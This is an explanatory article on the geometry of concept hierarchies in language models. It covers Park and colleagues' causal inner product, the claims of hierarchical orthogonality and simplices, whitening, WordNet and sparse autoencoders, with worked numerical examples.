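# How neural networks represent categories and hierarchies of concepts geometrically

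## Background: concept hierarchies, vectors and sparse autoencoders

Neural networks that process language compute with vectors, which are ordered lists of numbers. Many concepts form hierarchies. For example, a dog is a mammal, and a mammal is an animal. Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of neural networks, have asked whether these hierarchies correspond to recognisable geometric patterns in the vectors. This matters in practice because finding a concept inside a model, or adding it to the model's vectors to change the output, requires knowing which direction in the vector space represents that concept.

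Much of the discussion is about a proposal by Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*. They argue that sibling categories such as mammal, bird and fish are represented as the corners of a simplex, a shape that extends the triangle to any number of corners. They also argue that the step from a general concept to a more specific one, such as from animal to mammal, is orthogonal (at a right angle) to the vector for the general concept.

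### From text to token probabilities

A language model predicts text one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. Gemma-2B, the Google model on which Park and colleagues made most of their measurements, has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens. The model passes a text $x$ through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a new vector, called an activation, for every position in the text. The final layer's vector at the last position is the context embedding, $\lambda(x)$. In Gemma-2B it has 2,048 entries, so it is a point in a 2,048-dimensional space.

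The model also stores one fixed vector of the same length for each token $y$ in the vocabulary, the unembedding vector $\gamma(y)$. To predict the next token, it takes the dot product of the context embedding with every unembedding vector. Each token thereby gets a score, its logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(\lambda(x)^\top \gamma(y))}{\sum_{y'} \exp(\lambda(x)^\top \gamma(y'))}$$

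The sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary, so the probabilities add up to one. If a vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

The denominator cancels when one compares two tokens, which leaves a simple relation:

$$\log \frac{P(y_1 \mid x)}{P(y_0 \mid x)} = \lambda(x)^\top (\gamma(y_1) - \gamma(y_0))$$

Adding a vector $v$ to the context embedding changes the log-ratio of the two tokens' probabilities by $v^\top(\gamma(y_1) - \gamma(y_0))$, whatever the text. If $v$ is orthogonal to the difference between the vectors for "dog" and "cat", the odds of "dog" against "cat" do not change. Angles between vectors can therefore be used to predict how adding $v$ affects the model's output. This relation holds only for the final layer, because non-linear computation separates earlier layers from the output.

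Stretching the space of unembedding vectors and shrinking the space of context embeddings to match leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, but it changes the angles among the unembedding vectors. Park and colleagues therefore measure angles with a causal inner product, under which concepts that can vary independently have orthogonal representations. The language of a word and the sex of the person it refers to are two such concepts.

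### The linear representation hypothesis

According to the linear representation hypothesis, a neural network represents a feature of its input as a direction in the space of its activations. One direction might stand for "is French" and another for "is an animal", and moving an activation along a direction makes the corresponding feature stronger.

An early sign of such structure came from word vectors, where the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" is roughly the vector for "man" minus the vector for "woman". Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trace the current wording of the hypothesis to a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues and separate a strong form (all features are directions) from a weak one (some are). The strong form has clear counterexamples, such as the circle in which GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B arrange the days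 of the week. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong claim "almost certainly false" for transformer language models, but finds abundant evidence that directions approximate some features well. No failed case can refute the weak form, because a defender can always reply that the feature was not one of the "some". Lee and colleagues conclude that a testable claim has to specify the model, the layer, the feature and the data. They also note that the mathematical theory covers the final layer, while experiments usually find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers.

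Directions alone are not enough to represent a hierarchy, because they have no length. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that any positive multiple of a direction has the same qualitative effect. The result of subtracting "animal" from "mammal" would therefore depend on an arbitrary choice of lengths. Park and colleagues avoid this problem by assigning each feature a concept vector, which has a definite length as well as a direction.

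### Orthogonality, simplices and polytopes

The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries. Dividing it by the product of their lengths gives the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for orthogonal vectors and −1 for opposite ones.

In an invented two-dimensional example, animal is the vector (2, 0) and mammal is (2, 1). Their dot product is 2 × 2 + 0 × 1 = 4 and their lengths are 2 and about 2.24, so the cosine is about 0.89 and the angle is about 27 degrees. The parent and child are therefore not orthogonal to each other. Hierarchical orthogonality is the claim that the child-minus-parent difference is orthogonal to the parent. Here that difference is (0, 1), and its dot product with animal is 0. If bird is (2, −1), its difference from animal is also orthogonal to animal. The cosine between mammal and bird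 is 0.6, because both contain the same animal component.

A polytope is the convex hull of finitely many points, meaning the smallest region without dents that contains them. It is a simplex when none of the points lies in the flat space spanned by the others. Three points that are not on a line form a triangle, and four points that are not in one plane form a tetrahedron; both are simplices. A square is a polytope but not a simplex, because any three of its corners determine the plane that contains the fourth. Three points on a line also fail this condition, and their convex hull is a segment in which the middle point is not a corner.

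The example shows how both claims can hold at once. In two dimensions, with animal at (2, 0), any child whose difference from animal is orthogonal to animal must have the form (2, y), so a third sibling, fish, would have to lie on the same line as mammal and bird. A third dimension removes this restriction. If animal is at (2, 0, 0), mammal at (2, 1, 0), bird at (2, −1, 0) and fish at (2, 0, 1), the siblings form a triangle whose plane is orthogonal to the animal vector. Park and colleagues describe the whole hierarchy this way, with the subtypes of mammal forming a further simplex in other directions.

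Drawings in two or three dimensions are a poor guide to high-dimensional spaces. Two random directions in a plane have an average absolute cosine of about 0.64. In $d$ dimensions the typical absolute cosine is about $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is 0.02 for Gemma-2B's 2,048 dimensions, so random vectors there are nearly orthogonal. Random points also form a simplex when there are far fewer points than dimensions. A small cosine or a simplex is therefore weak evidence unless it is compared with what unrelated vectors would produce.

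### Hierarchies as nested sets, and WordNet

Park and colleagues connect the geometry with meaning by assigning to each attribute the set of tokens that have it. The set for mammal contains tokens such as "dog", "cats" and "Tiger". One attribute is subordinate to another when its set lies inside the other's. For example, every dog word is a mammal word, and every mammal word is an animal word. The definition requires only this inclusion, so it also covers arbitrary lists. Park and colleagues give an example in which the child set is "dog", "sandwich" and "running" and the parent set adds "France", "scientist" and "diamond". A geometric pattern could therefore reflect the meaning of the categories or merely the nesting of the lists.

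Researchers who need many real categories usually take them from WordNet, a dictionary database that psychologists and linguists at Princeton University began in 1985. It groups nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs into synsets, sets of synonyms that each stand for one concept. Version 3.0 has 117,659 synsets, including 82,115 for nouns and 13,767 for verbs, according to WordNet's *wnstats*. Links connect each synset to more general ones, called hypernyms, and more specific ones, called hyponyms. In *Introduction to WordNet*, Miller, Beckwith and colleagues (1993) count x as a hyponym of y if native speakers accept a sentence of the form "An x is a (kind of) y". A hyponym inherits all the features of its hypernym and adds at least one of its own. Chains of these links can be long. For example, the chain from dog to animal passes through canine, carnivore, placental mammal, mammal, vertebrate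 and chordate.

WordNet is not a perfect tree, because a synset can have more than one hypernym. A spoon, for example, is both cutlery and a container. Koeva and Hristov (2023), in *Resolving Multiple Hyperonymy*, counted 1,421 such noun synsets in version 3.0, or 1.7% of all noun synsets, and 31 such verb synsets. Some of the double links are redundant. Helium is linked to both "chemical element" and "noble gas", although "noble gas" already falls under "chemical element". The effect is wider than the percentage suggests, because "person" falls under both "organism" and "causal agent", and so does every kind of person below it. Devitt and Vogel, in *The Topology of WordNet*, found multiple parents for 2.28% of the nouns in an older version, at all depths of the hierarchy. When Park and colleagues compute child-minus-parent differences, they keep one parent and ignore the rest.

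Words with several senses, which make up about 17% of the words in WordNet (Miller, 1995), cause a different difficulty. "Board" belongs to one synset with "plank" and to another with "committee". A language model has only one unembedding vector for the token, so that vector has to count as an example of both concepts.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network used to look for concepts without a predefined list such as WordNet. It learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large collection, called its dictionary. This is useful because a model can represent more concepts than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap slightly, which is known as superposition, and single entries of an activation then rarely mean anything on their own.

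Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, write the encoder and the decoder as follows, for an activation $a$:

$$f = \sigma(W_{enc}\, a + b_{enc})$$

$$\hat{a} = W_{dec}\, f + b_{dec}$$

The SAE learns the matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$. The function $\sigma$ is typically a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of $f$ is a latent, which "fires" on an activation when it is not zero. Each latent has a direction, a column of $W_{dec}$. The reconstruction $\hat{a}$ is the sum of the directions of the latents that fire, each multiplied by its latent's value, plus the offset. An SAE usually has many more latents than the activation has dimensions. Chanin and colleagues worked mostly with SAEs of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents for the model Gemma-2-2B.

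Training has to balance accuracy against sparsity, and a common loss function has a term for each:

$$\text{loss} = \lVert a - \hat{a} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha \lVert f \rVert_1$$

The reconstruction loss, on the left, is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The sparsity penalty adds up the strengths of all the latents, and the number $\alpha$ sets its weight. Researchers want to keep L0, the number of latents that fire, small, but L0 changes only in whole-number steps and so provides no useful gradient for training. The sum of strengths, the L1 norm, is a smoother substitute. However, an SAE could lower this penalty without becoming any sparser by halving every strength and doubling the length of every decoder direction. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) prevents this in the usual way, by holding the decoder directions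 at unit length. Another design drops the L1 penalty and keeps only the $K$ strongest latents for each activation.

The sparsity objective discourages an SAE from using a separate latent for each level of a hierarchy. Chanin and colleagues define a hierarchy among features by the rule that the parent is active whenever the child is. This is set inclusion again, applied to activations instead of vocabulary words. An SAE with one latent per concept would need three active latents for a text about a dog: dog, mammal and animal. A single dog latent that included all three directions would be sparser. The resulting failure is called feature absorption, in which the general latent doesn't activate because a more specific one already includes its direction.

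### The questions in dispute

Park and colleagues prove that sibling concepts form a simplex if the model can produce any probability distribution over them. How closely trained models meet this condition is an empirical question, and finding simplices in them may not be informative, because random points form simplices too. The claim that refining a concept adds a vector orthogonal to the parent's follows exactly for ideal concept vectors, but holds at best approximately for vectors estimated from a real vocabulary.

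Others doubt that flat space suits trees. The number of nodes in a tree can grow exponentially with depth, and the volume of a ball in hyperbolic space, which is curved, grows exponentially with its radius. Low-dimensional embeddings of trees can therefore be more accurate in hyperbolic space than in flat space. Park and colleagues report finding no link to hyperbolic geometry in language models.

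It is also unclear whether the dictionaries that SAEs learn reflect the hierarchy. Park and colleagues expect difficulty because the vectors for animal, mammal and bird point in such similar directions that a method looking for each as a separate feature may fail to distinguish them.

The remaining dispute, which affects all the others, is over how much of the reported structure would appear in any high-dimensional space, even one that encodes no meaning. Park and colleagues tried to rule out that the structure was an artifact of high dimensionality by replacing the true parent with a randomly chosen concept, which made the orthogonality disappear. Lee and colleagues reply that this contrast is largely trivial, because a random vector is nearly orthogonal to the child, so subtracting it from the child necessarily leaves a difference with a large component along that vector.

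## The causal inner product and why it is used

Whether a child-minus-parent difference is orthogonal to its parent depends on how we measure angles, which training a language model does not determine. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) proposed measuring them with the causal inner product, which the later work on hierarchies adopts.

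### Why training does not fix the angles

Take any invertible matrix $A$ and any constant vector $\beta$, and replace all the vectors in the final layer as follows:

$$g(y) = A\gamma(y) + \beta, \qquad \ell(x) = A^{-\top}\lambda(x)$$

Here $A^{-\top}$ is the inverse of the transpose of $A$. The new logit of token $y$ is

$$\ell(x)^\top g(y) = \lambda(x)^\top A^{-1}\left(A\gamma(y) + \beta\right) = \lambda(x)^\top\gamma(y) + \lambda(x)^\top A^{-1}\beta$$

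The last term is the same for every token, so it cancels in the softmax and every probability stays the same. The training loss also stays the same, because it depends on the vectors only through the probabilities. But the dot product between two unembedding differences $u$ and $v$ becomes $(Au)^\top(Av) = u^\top A^\top A\, v$, which equals $u^\top v$ for every $u$ and $v$ only if $A$ is a rotation or a reflection. Two models with identical predictions can therefore differ in whether "queen" minus "king" is orthogonal to "roi" minus "king".

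Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, showed the effect in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. He applied an invertible matrix to the hidden activations and its inverse to the weights that read them. The predictions stayed identical, but the cosine between a pair of activations changed by 0.13 on average, and about eight of each activation's ten nearest neighbours stayed the same.

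Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, point out that invertible affine maps preserve straight lines and the dimensions of subspaces, but not angles or lengths. Hierarchical orthogonality therefore depends on the choice of inner product, but whether a set of points forms a simplex does not, because an invertible map cannot move a corner into the flat space spanned by the others.

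### Causally separable concepts

Park, Choe and Veitch base their choice of inner product on meaning. They treat a concept as a binary variable that the context influences and that influences the next word. The concept male⇒female, for example, has counterfactual pairs such as "man" and "woman" or "king" and "queen", in which the two words differ only in that concept. The direction of the arrow sets the sign of the concept's vector, so female⇒male has the opposite vector.

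Two concepts are causally separable if an output exists for every combination of their values. Male⇒female and English⇒French are causally separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" fill all four combinations. English⇒French and English⇒Russian are not, because a word can't be changed into both French and Russian at once. The definition depends on which combinations are possible, not on how common they are. If French texts were mostly about men, language and sex would be correlated in the data but still causally separable.

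### One concept, two vectors

A concept can have one vector in the space of context embeddings and another in the space of unembedding vectors. In the unembedding space, male⇒female is the direction $\bar\gamma_W$ shared by "queen" minus "king" and "woman" minus "man". This direction works as a probe because its dot product with a context embedding gives the log-odds of "queen" over "king", up to a positive factor.

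Steering the model requires a vector in the other space. The direction $\bar\lambda_W$ is the difference between the context embeddings of two texts that differ only in the concept, such as "She is the monarch of England, " and "He is the monarch of England, ". Adding it to a context embedding should raise the odds of female words and leave every causally separable concept $Z$ alone. In terms of dot products, this means

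$$\bar\lambda_W^\top\bar\gamma_W > 0, \qquad \bar\lambda_W^\top\bar\gamma_Z = 0$$

Prompts that differ in exactly one concept are hard to find, but word pairs are easy to collect, so it would help to compute the steering vector from word pairs.

A causal inner product provides the conversion. It is any inner product $\langle u, v\rangle_C = u^\top M v$, with $M$ a symmetric positive definite matrix, for which $\langle\bar\gamma_W, \bar\gamma_Z\rangle_C = 0$ whenever $W$ and $Z$ are causally separable. Park, Choe and Veitch prove that $M\bar\gamma_W$ is then the steering vector $\bar\lambda_W$, up to a positive factor. The vector $M\bar\gamma_W$ has a positive dot product with $\bar\gamma_W$, because $M$ is positive definite, and a zero dot product with $\bar\gamma_Z$ for every separable $Z$, by definition. If $\bar\gamma_W$ and the vectors of some of these separable concepts form a basis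 of the space, only one direction satisfies both conditions. The earlier change of coordinates, with $A = M^{1/2}$, makes the two vectors for each concept point the same way and turns the causal inner product into the ordinary dot product.

### From the definition to a covariance matrix

The definition does not say how to find $M$. Testing it against every pair of separable concepts would take more concepts than anyone can estimate, so Park, Choe and Veitch add a statistical assumption. They assume that, for a word drawn uniformly at random from the vocabulary, its value on one concept gives no information about its value on a causally separable one. For example, knowing that the word is French gives little information about whether it refers to a man or a woman. Formally, $\bar\lambda_W^\top\gamma$ and $\bar\lambda_Z^\top\gamma$ are independent, although the proof needs only that they are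 uncorrelated.

Suppose also that a causal inner product exists, and that there are $d$ mutually separable concepts, where $d$ is the dimension of the space, whose vectors form a basis. Scale each vector to length one under the causal inner product and put them in the columns of a matrix $G$. Orthogonality then means $G^\top M G = I$, which gives $M^{-1} = GG^\top$. The columns of $MG$ are the steering vectors, and the assumption that their projections are uncorrelated gives

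$$G^\top M\,\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)\,M G = D^{-1}$$

for some diagonal matrix $D$ with positive entries. Combining the two equations yields $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma) = G D^{-1} G^\top$. If $D$ is the identity, this is $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma) = M^{-1}$, and the inner product has a formula that anyone can compute from the model's weights:

$$\langle u, v\rangle_C = u^\top\,\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\,v$$

The relation that contains $D$ follows from the assumptions, but setting $D$ to the identity is a choice. Park, Choe and Veitch state that they have no principle for picking a unique $D$. Orthogonality supplies $d(d-1)/2$ equations, while an inner product has $d(d+1)/2$ free entries, so $d$ numbers remain undetermined. They correspond to the relative lengths of the basis concepts. In LLaMA-2-7B, the Meta model they tested, $d$ is 4,096.

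### A worked example

Suppose the unembedding vectors have two entries and a diagonal covariance matrix with entries 9 and 1, so the vocabulary spreads three times as widely along the first axis as along the second. Suppose two concepts have the vectors (3, 1) and (3, −1). Their dot product is 9 − 1 = 8 and each has squared length 10, so their cosine is 0.8 and the concepts look closely related.

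Whitening recentres the vectors and rescales them linearly so that their covariance is the identity matrix. Here it divides the first entry by 3, because $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1/2}$ is diagonal with entries 1/3 and 1. The concept vectors become (1, 1) and (1, −1), which have cosine 0. Most of their apparent similarity came from the first axis, along which all words vary a lot. Multiplying the first entry of each context embedding by 3 keeps the predictions unchanged. For example, the context embedding (1, 2) becomes (3, 2), and its dot products with the two concept vectors remain 5 and 1.

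The same example shows what the choice of $D$ affects. Consider a second inner product, with

$$M' = \frac{1}{144}\begin{pmatrix}5 & 9\\ 9 & 45\end{pmatrix}$$

$M'$ also makes (3, 1) and (3, −1) orthogonal, and it satisfies the derived relation with a different $D$. But it can give different angles from whitening for vectors that mix the two concepts. The sum of the concept vectors, (6, 0), and their difference, (0, 2), are orthogonal after whitening but have a cosine of 0.6 under $M'$. So evidence that separable concepts are orthogonal cannot by itself show that whitening gives the correct angle between two other vectors.

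In the 2025 work on hierarchies, Park and colleagues whiten the vocabulary in this way:

$$g(y) = \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1/2}\left(\gamma(y) - \mathbb{E}[\gamma]\right)$$

Subtracting the mean $\mathbb{E}[\gamma]$ does not change differences such as "queen" minus "king", but it does change a vector estimated from the words of a single category, such as animal. The softmax also leaves the choice of origin free. The mean is used as the origin because the projection of a random word on any direction is then close to zero.

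### The experiment with counterfactual pairs

Park, Choe and Veitch tested the construction on LLaMA-2-7B, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. They used 27 concepts: 22 from a published set of word analogies, four pairs of languages, and frequent⇒infrequent. Each concept had between 4 and 63 word pairs. Both words in a pair had to be single tokens. This excluded words such as "princess", which the model splits into "prin" and "cess". The French words "bas" and "est" caused noise because the same tokens also begin "basalt" and "estuary".

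For each concept, they averaged the differences within the pairs to get a direction. To avoid circularity, they checked each pair against a direction computed from only the other pairs, and compared the result with 100,000 random word pairs. In 26 of the 27 concepts, the counterfactual pairs lined up with the direction much better than random pairs did. The exception was thing⇒part (for example, "bus" and "seats").

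Most of the 27 directions were nearly orthogonal to one another under the estimated inner product. The exceptions mostly made sense. The ten verb concepts overlapped with one another, as did the language pairs. The direction for capitalisation overlapped with every language pair except French⇒Spanish, perhaps because German capitalises all nouns, while French and Spanish have similar rules. But the ordinary dot product also made most separable concepts nearly orthogonal in LLaMA-2, so the pattern in this model is only modest evidence for the new inner product. Gemma-2B gives a clearer comparison, because the causal inner product still reflected the concepts' meanings there and the ordinary dot product did not. The researchers suggest that this difference may arise because Gemma uses the same vectors for reading tokens and for predicting them. Yao and colleagues summarise a later objection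 that high dimension and whitening can produce near-orthogonality without learned structure.

The steering test used 15 prompts for which the model's most likely next word was "king", such as "Long live the". Adding $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\bar\gamma_W$ for male⇒female raised the log-odds of "queen" over "king" and left those of "King" over "king" roughly constant. When a large enough multiple was added, "queen" became the most likely word after "Long live the" and "king" dropped out of the top five. On another prompt, "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", "woman" was the most likely next word and "queen" the second most likely.

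### What the construction leaves out

The assumption about random words concerns draws in which every token is equally likely. Park, Choe and Veitch chose uniform draws because separable concepts may well be correlated in natural text. The covariance therefore gives a rare word fragment as much weight as "the". In *Zipfian Whitening*, Yokoi, Kurita and colleagues (2024) weighted each word by its frequency instead. On a benchmark of sentence similarity, GloVe word vectors scored 46.2 without processing, 52.2 after uniform whitening and 66.9 after frequency-weighted whitening. The weighting can thus matter a great deal. But this result doesn't show that uniform weights are wrong for the causal inner product, because Yokoi and colleagues didn't test unembedding vectors of large language models or separable concepts. Their theory also places models trained with the usual softmax loss in the uniform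 family.

The method is also limited by its reliance on counterfactual pairs. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that truthfulness has no single-token pairs and that one pair of words can differ in several concepts at once. The 2025 work on hierarchies partly removes this restriction by representing a feature such as "is an animal", which has no natural opposite, as a vector.

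The softmax argument for whitening also applies only to the final layer, whereas many later studies measure angles in hidden layers. One alternative is to use the covariance of the activations. To compare linear probes for truthfulness, *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) weights the dot product of two probes by the covariance of the activations on the test data, so that directions along which the activations hardly vary contribute little. This similarity predicted how well a probe trained on one domain worked on another with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the plain cosine. This measure is narrower in scope than the causal inner product, because the covariance, and therefore the angle, depends on the data set.

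Other researchers still use the 2023 inner product. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) applies it to concepts in several languages and treats values near zero as a sign that the concepts are approximately separable. The definition only guarantees that separable concepts have orthogonal vectors. Values can also be near zero because the vectors are unrelated in some other way, or because the space has thousands of dimensions.

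### Geometry that changes with the context

The same research group has since moved from a fixed inner product to one that depends on the prediction. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, start from the idea that two context embeddings are close if they lead to similar predictions. The usual measure of the gap between two probability distributions is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a small change $\delta$ to the context embedding, it is approximately

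$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top\,\mathrm{Cov}[\gamma \mid \lambda]\,\delta$$

where $\mathrm{Cov}[\gamma \mid \lambda]$ is the covariance of the unembedding vectors when each token is weighted by its current probability. The matrix is different for every context.

The older formula is the special case $\lambda = 0$, where every logit is zero, all tokens are equally likely, and $\mathrm{Cov}[\gamma \mid \lambda]$ is exactly the uniform covariance used for whitening. To steer with a probe $\beta_W$, the new method, dual steering, repeatedly solves $\mathrm{Cov}[\gamma \mid \lambda]\,\Delta\lambda = \varepsilon\beta_W$ for a small step $\Delta\lambda$, where $\varepsilon$ sets the step size. The 2023 recipe solves the same kind of equation once, with the uniform covariance. Real predictions are far from uniform. If nearly all the probability is on "father" and "uncle", the covariance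 contains almost no variation in the direction of "mother", and the equation may have no solution. The researchers avoid this by adding a small multiple of the identity matrix to the covariance.

They also criticise the evidence from log-odds in the earlier experiments. Suppose "king" and "King" have probabilities 0.4 and 0.1, and an intervention lowers them to 0.04 and 0.01. The log-odds between the two words are unchanged, although nine tenths of their combined probability has moved to other words. In tests on Gemma-3-4B, they therefore measured how much the probabilities of unrelated tokens changed. Dual steering changed these probabilities less than adding the probe vector directly, though direct addition did about as well by KL divergence with some probes. The tests did not include steering vectors from the causal inner product, so they show a weakness of unadjusted addition but not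 how much worse the fixed covariance would do.

*FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extends this metric to hidden layers. It computes the matrix $J$ that describes how the final context embedding responds to small changes in a hidden activation, and uses $J^\top\mathrm{Cov}[\gamma \mid \lambda]\,J$ as the metric at that layer. In tests on verb endings, the same method with a Euclidean metric typically disturbed other predictions more for the same change in the target concept, by a factor of 1.3 in GPT-2 Small, 1.8 in Llama-3-8B and 2.5 in Qwen3-8B. No single inner product for the whole model can reproduce the *FishBack* metric, because it varies with layer and text.

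Measuring geometry through predictions lets researchers compare different models without aligning their coordinates. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, gave ten models the same texts and ranked pairs of texts by how different the predicted next-token distributions were. These rankings had a mean correlation of 0.88 across models, compared with 0.62 for rankings by distance between middle-layer activations. However, the distances between predictions compare whole contexts and do not determine the angle between the vectors for animal and mammal. Defining that angle still requires choosing an inner product, and the work on hierarchies uses the whitened one.

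## The proof that hierarchy implies orthogonality and simplices

In their 2025 work on hierarchies, Park and colleagues first specify how adding a concept's vector to a context embedding should change the predictions, then derive the geometry from that. Their results cover only the final layer, and they leave the geometry of the inner layers as an open question. Below, $g(y)$ is the unembedding vector of token $y$ and $\ell$ is a context embedding, both in coordinates where the causal inner product is the ordinary dot product.

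### What adding "animal" must leave alone

The 2023 definition of a steering vector required only that the vector leave causally separable concepts unchanged. That suits contrasts such as male⇒female, but it is too weak for a feature such as "is an animal". Mammal⇒bird is not causally separable from "is an animal", because nothing can be a bird without being an animal. A direction that made animal words more likely and also raised the odds of "dog" relative to "robin" would therefore satisfy the definition, although it mixes animal with mammal.

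Park and colleagues close this gap by protecting subordinate concepts too. A vector $\bar\ell_W$ represents the binary concept $W$ if

$$P(W=1 \mid \ell + \alpha\bar\ell_W) > P(W=1 \mid \ell), \qquad P(Z \mid \ell + \alpha\bar\ell_W) = P(Z \mid \ell)$$

for every context $\ell$, every $\alpha > 0$ and every concept $Z$ that is either causally separable from $W$ or subordinate to it. A contrast is subordinate to "is an animal" if both its values fall on the same side of the animal boundary. Mammal⇒bird qualifies because both are inside, and car⇒flower qualifies because both are outside.

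In the proofs, the odds between the two values of $Z$ stay constant. The probability of "car" falls when animal words become more likely, but by the same factor as the probability of "flower". This condition is demanding because adding the animal vector must not even make "zoo" more likely relative to "the", since neither word is an animal.

### Theorem 4: how the vector gets a length

Suppose the unit vector $\bar\ell_W$ meets the definition for "is an animal". The contrast between "dog" and "robin" is subordinate to this feature, so adding $\bar\ell_W$ cannot change their relative odds. Adding it changes their log-odds by $\bar\ell_W^\top(g(\text{dog}) - g(\text{robin}))$, so this number must be zero. The same holds for any two animal words, so all animal words have the same dot product with $\bar\ell_W$. By the same argument, all non-animal words share a second value. The first condition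 in the definition implies that the animal value is larger.

The softmax leaves the origin of the unembedding vectors free, so we can move the origin until the non-animal value is zero. This gives Theorem 4:

$$\bar\ell_W^\top g(y) = \begin{cases} b_w & \text{if } y \text{ is an animal word} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad \text{with } b_w > 0$$

Moving the origin this way handles one feature at a time. If a $d$-dimensional space has $d$ features with linearly independent directions, then $d$ linear equations determine a single origin that works for all of them.

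A direction can now receive a length. Park and colleagues pick the multiple of the direction whose squared length equals its dot product with a member word. If the unit direction has dot product $\beta$ with every animal word, this multiple has length $\beta$. In geometric terms, a perpendicular dropped from any animal word onto the line through the animal direction lands on the tip of the animal vector. The concept vector $\bar\ell_w$ then satisfies what the rest of this section calls the token condition:

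$$\bar\ell_w^\top g(y) = \lVert\bar\ell_w\rVert^2 \ \text{ for words under } w, \qquad \bar\ell_w^\top g(y) = 0 \ \text{ for all other words}$$

### Contrasts as differences, categories as polytopes

Because feature vectors have definite lengths, we can subtract them, and the vector for the contrast mammal⇒bird is the bird vector minus the mammal vector. By the token condition, its dot product is $\lVert\bar\ell_{\text{bird}}\rVert^2$ with every bird word, $-\lVert\bar\ell_{\text{mammal}}\rVert^2$ with every mammal word and zero with every other word. Adding it therefore raises the odds of bird words relative to mammal words, but does not change the odds between two bird words, two mammal words or two words in neither category.

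For a category with more than two values, such as {mammal, bird, fish}, Park and colleagues define the representation as the convex hull of the values' concept vectors. The claim that categories "are polytopes" is close to true by definition, because any finite list of vectors has a convex hull. The substantive claim is that the vectors exist. If they do, a corollary implies a testable result. After projection onto the space spanned by the differences between these vectors, all words with the same value should land on a single point, and words with none of the values should land on zero.

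### Theorem 8: four right angles

Theorem 8 assumes that exact concept vectors exist for all the features involved. It has four parts, given here with animals as the example:

- (a) Animal is orthogonal to mammal minus animal.
- (b) Animal is orthogonal to bird minus mammal.
- (c) Animal minus plant is orthogonal to bird minus mammal.
- (d) Mammal minus animal is orthogonal to dog minus mammal, where dog is a concept under mammal.

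Most of the work goes into part (a). For a parent $w$ and a child $z$, the token condition gives the dot products of the child-minus-parent difference with every word:

$$(\bar\ell_z - \bar\ell_w)^\top g(y) = \begin{cases} \lVert\bar\ell_z\rVert^2 - \lVert\bar\ell_w\rVert^2 & \text{for words under the child} \\ -\lVert\bar\ell_w\rVert^2 & \text{for other words under the parent} \\ 0 & \text{for words outside the parent} \end{cases}$$

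The difference mammal minus animal therefore separates mammals from other animals and does not distinguish among non-animals. Park and colleagues conclude that it represents the contrast "other animal"⇒mammal. Both sides of this contrast are animals, so the contrast is subordinate to "is an animal", and adding the animal vector must not change it. They then use the causal inner product to conclude that the animal vector and the difference vector are orthogonal.

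Part (b) follows by subtraction, since animal is orthogonal to both mammal minus animal and bird minus animal. For part (c), mammal and bird both fall outside plant, so plant must also be orthogonal to bird minus mammal, and subtracting this from (b) gives the result. Part (d) needs only algebra. Part (a) is equivalent to saying that the dot product of an ancestor with a descendant equals the ancestor's squared length. Expanding the product in (d) therefore gives

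$$(\bar\ell_{\text{mammal}} - \bar\ell_{\text{animal}})^\top(\bar\ell_{\text{dog}} - \bar\ell_{\text{mammal}}) = \lVert\bar\ell_{\text{mammal}}\rVert^2 - \lVert\bar\ell_{\text{mammal}}\rVert^2 - \lVert\bar\ell_{\text{animal}}\rVert^2 + \lVert\bar\ell_{\text{animal}}\rVert^2 = 0$$

It also follows from (a), by Pythagoras, that a child's vector is longer than its parent's.

Later work sometimes cites the theorem more loosely. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), a paper on sparse autoencoders, summarises it as saying that parent and child concepts tend to span orthogonal subspaces. Under the theorem, however, the vectors for animal and mammal can't be orthogonal, because their dot product equals the squared length of the animal vector, which is never zero. The animal vector is instead orthogonal to the difference between the two, which Park and colleagues write in their conference talk as "animal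 ⊥ mammal − animal". The looser wording is accurate for differences at separate levels, as in parts (c) and (d).

### A worked example

Take three animal words in a three-dimensional space: "dog" at (2, −1, 3), "robin" at (2, −1, −3) and "trout" at (2, −4, 0). All non-animal words, such as "car", are at the origin. Let the concept vectors be animal (2, 0, 0), mammal (2, 1, 1) and bird (2, 1, −1). Their squared lengths are 4, 6 and 6. The dot products are:

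| Word | animal | mammal | bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| robin | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| trout | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| car | 0 | 0 | 0 |

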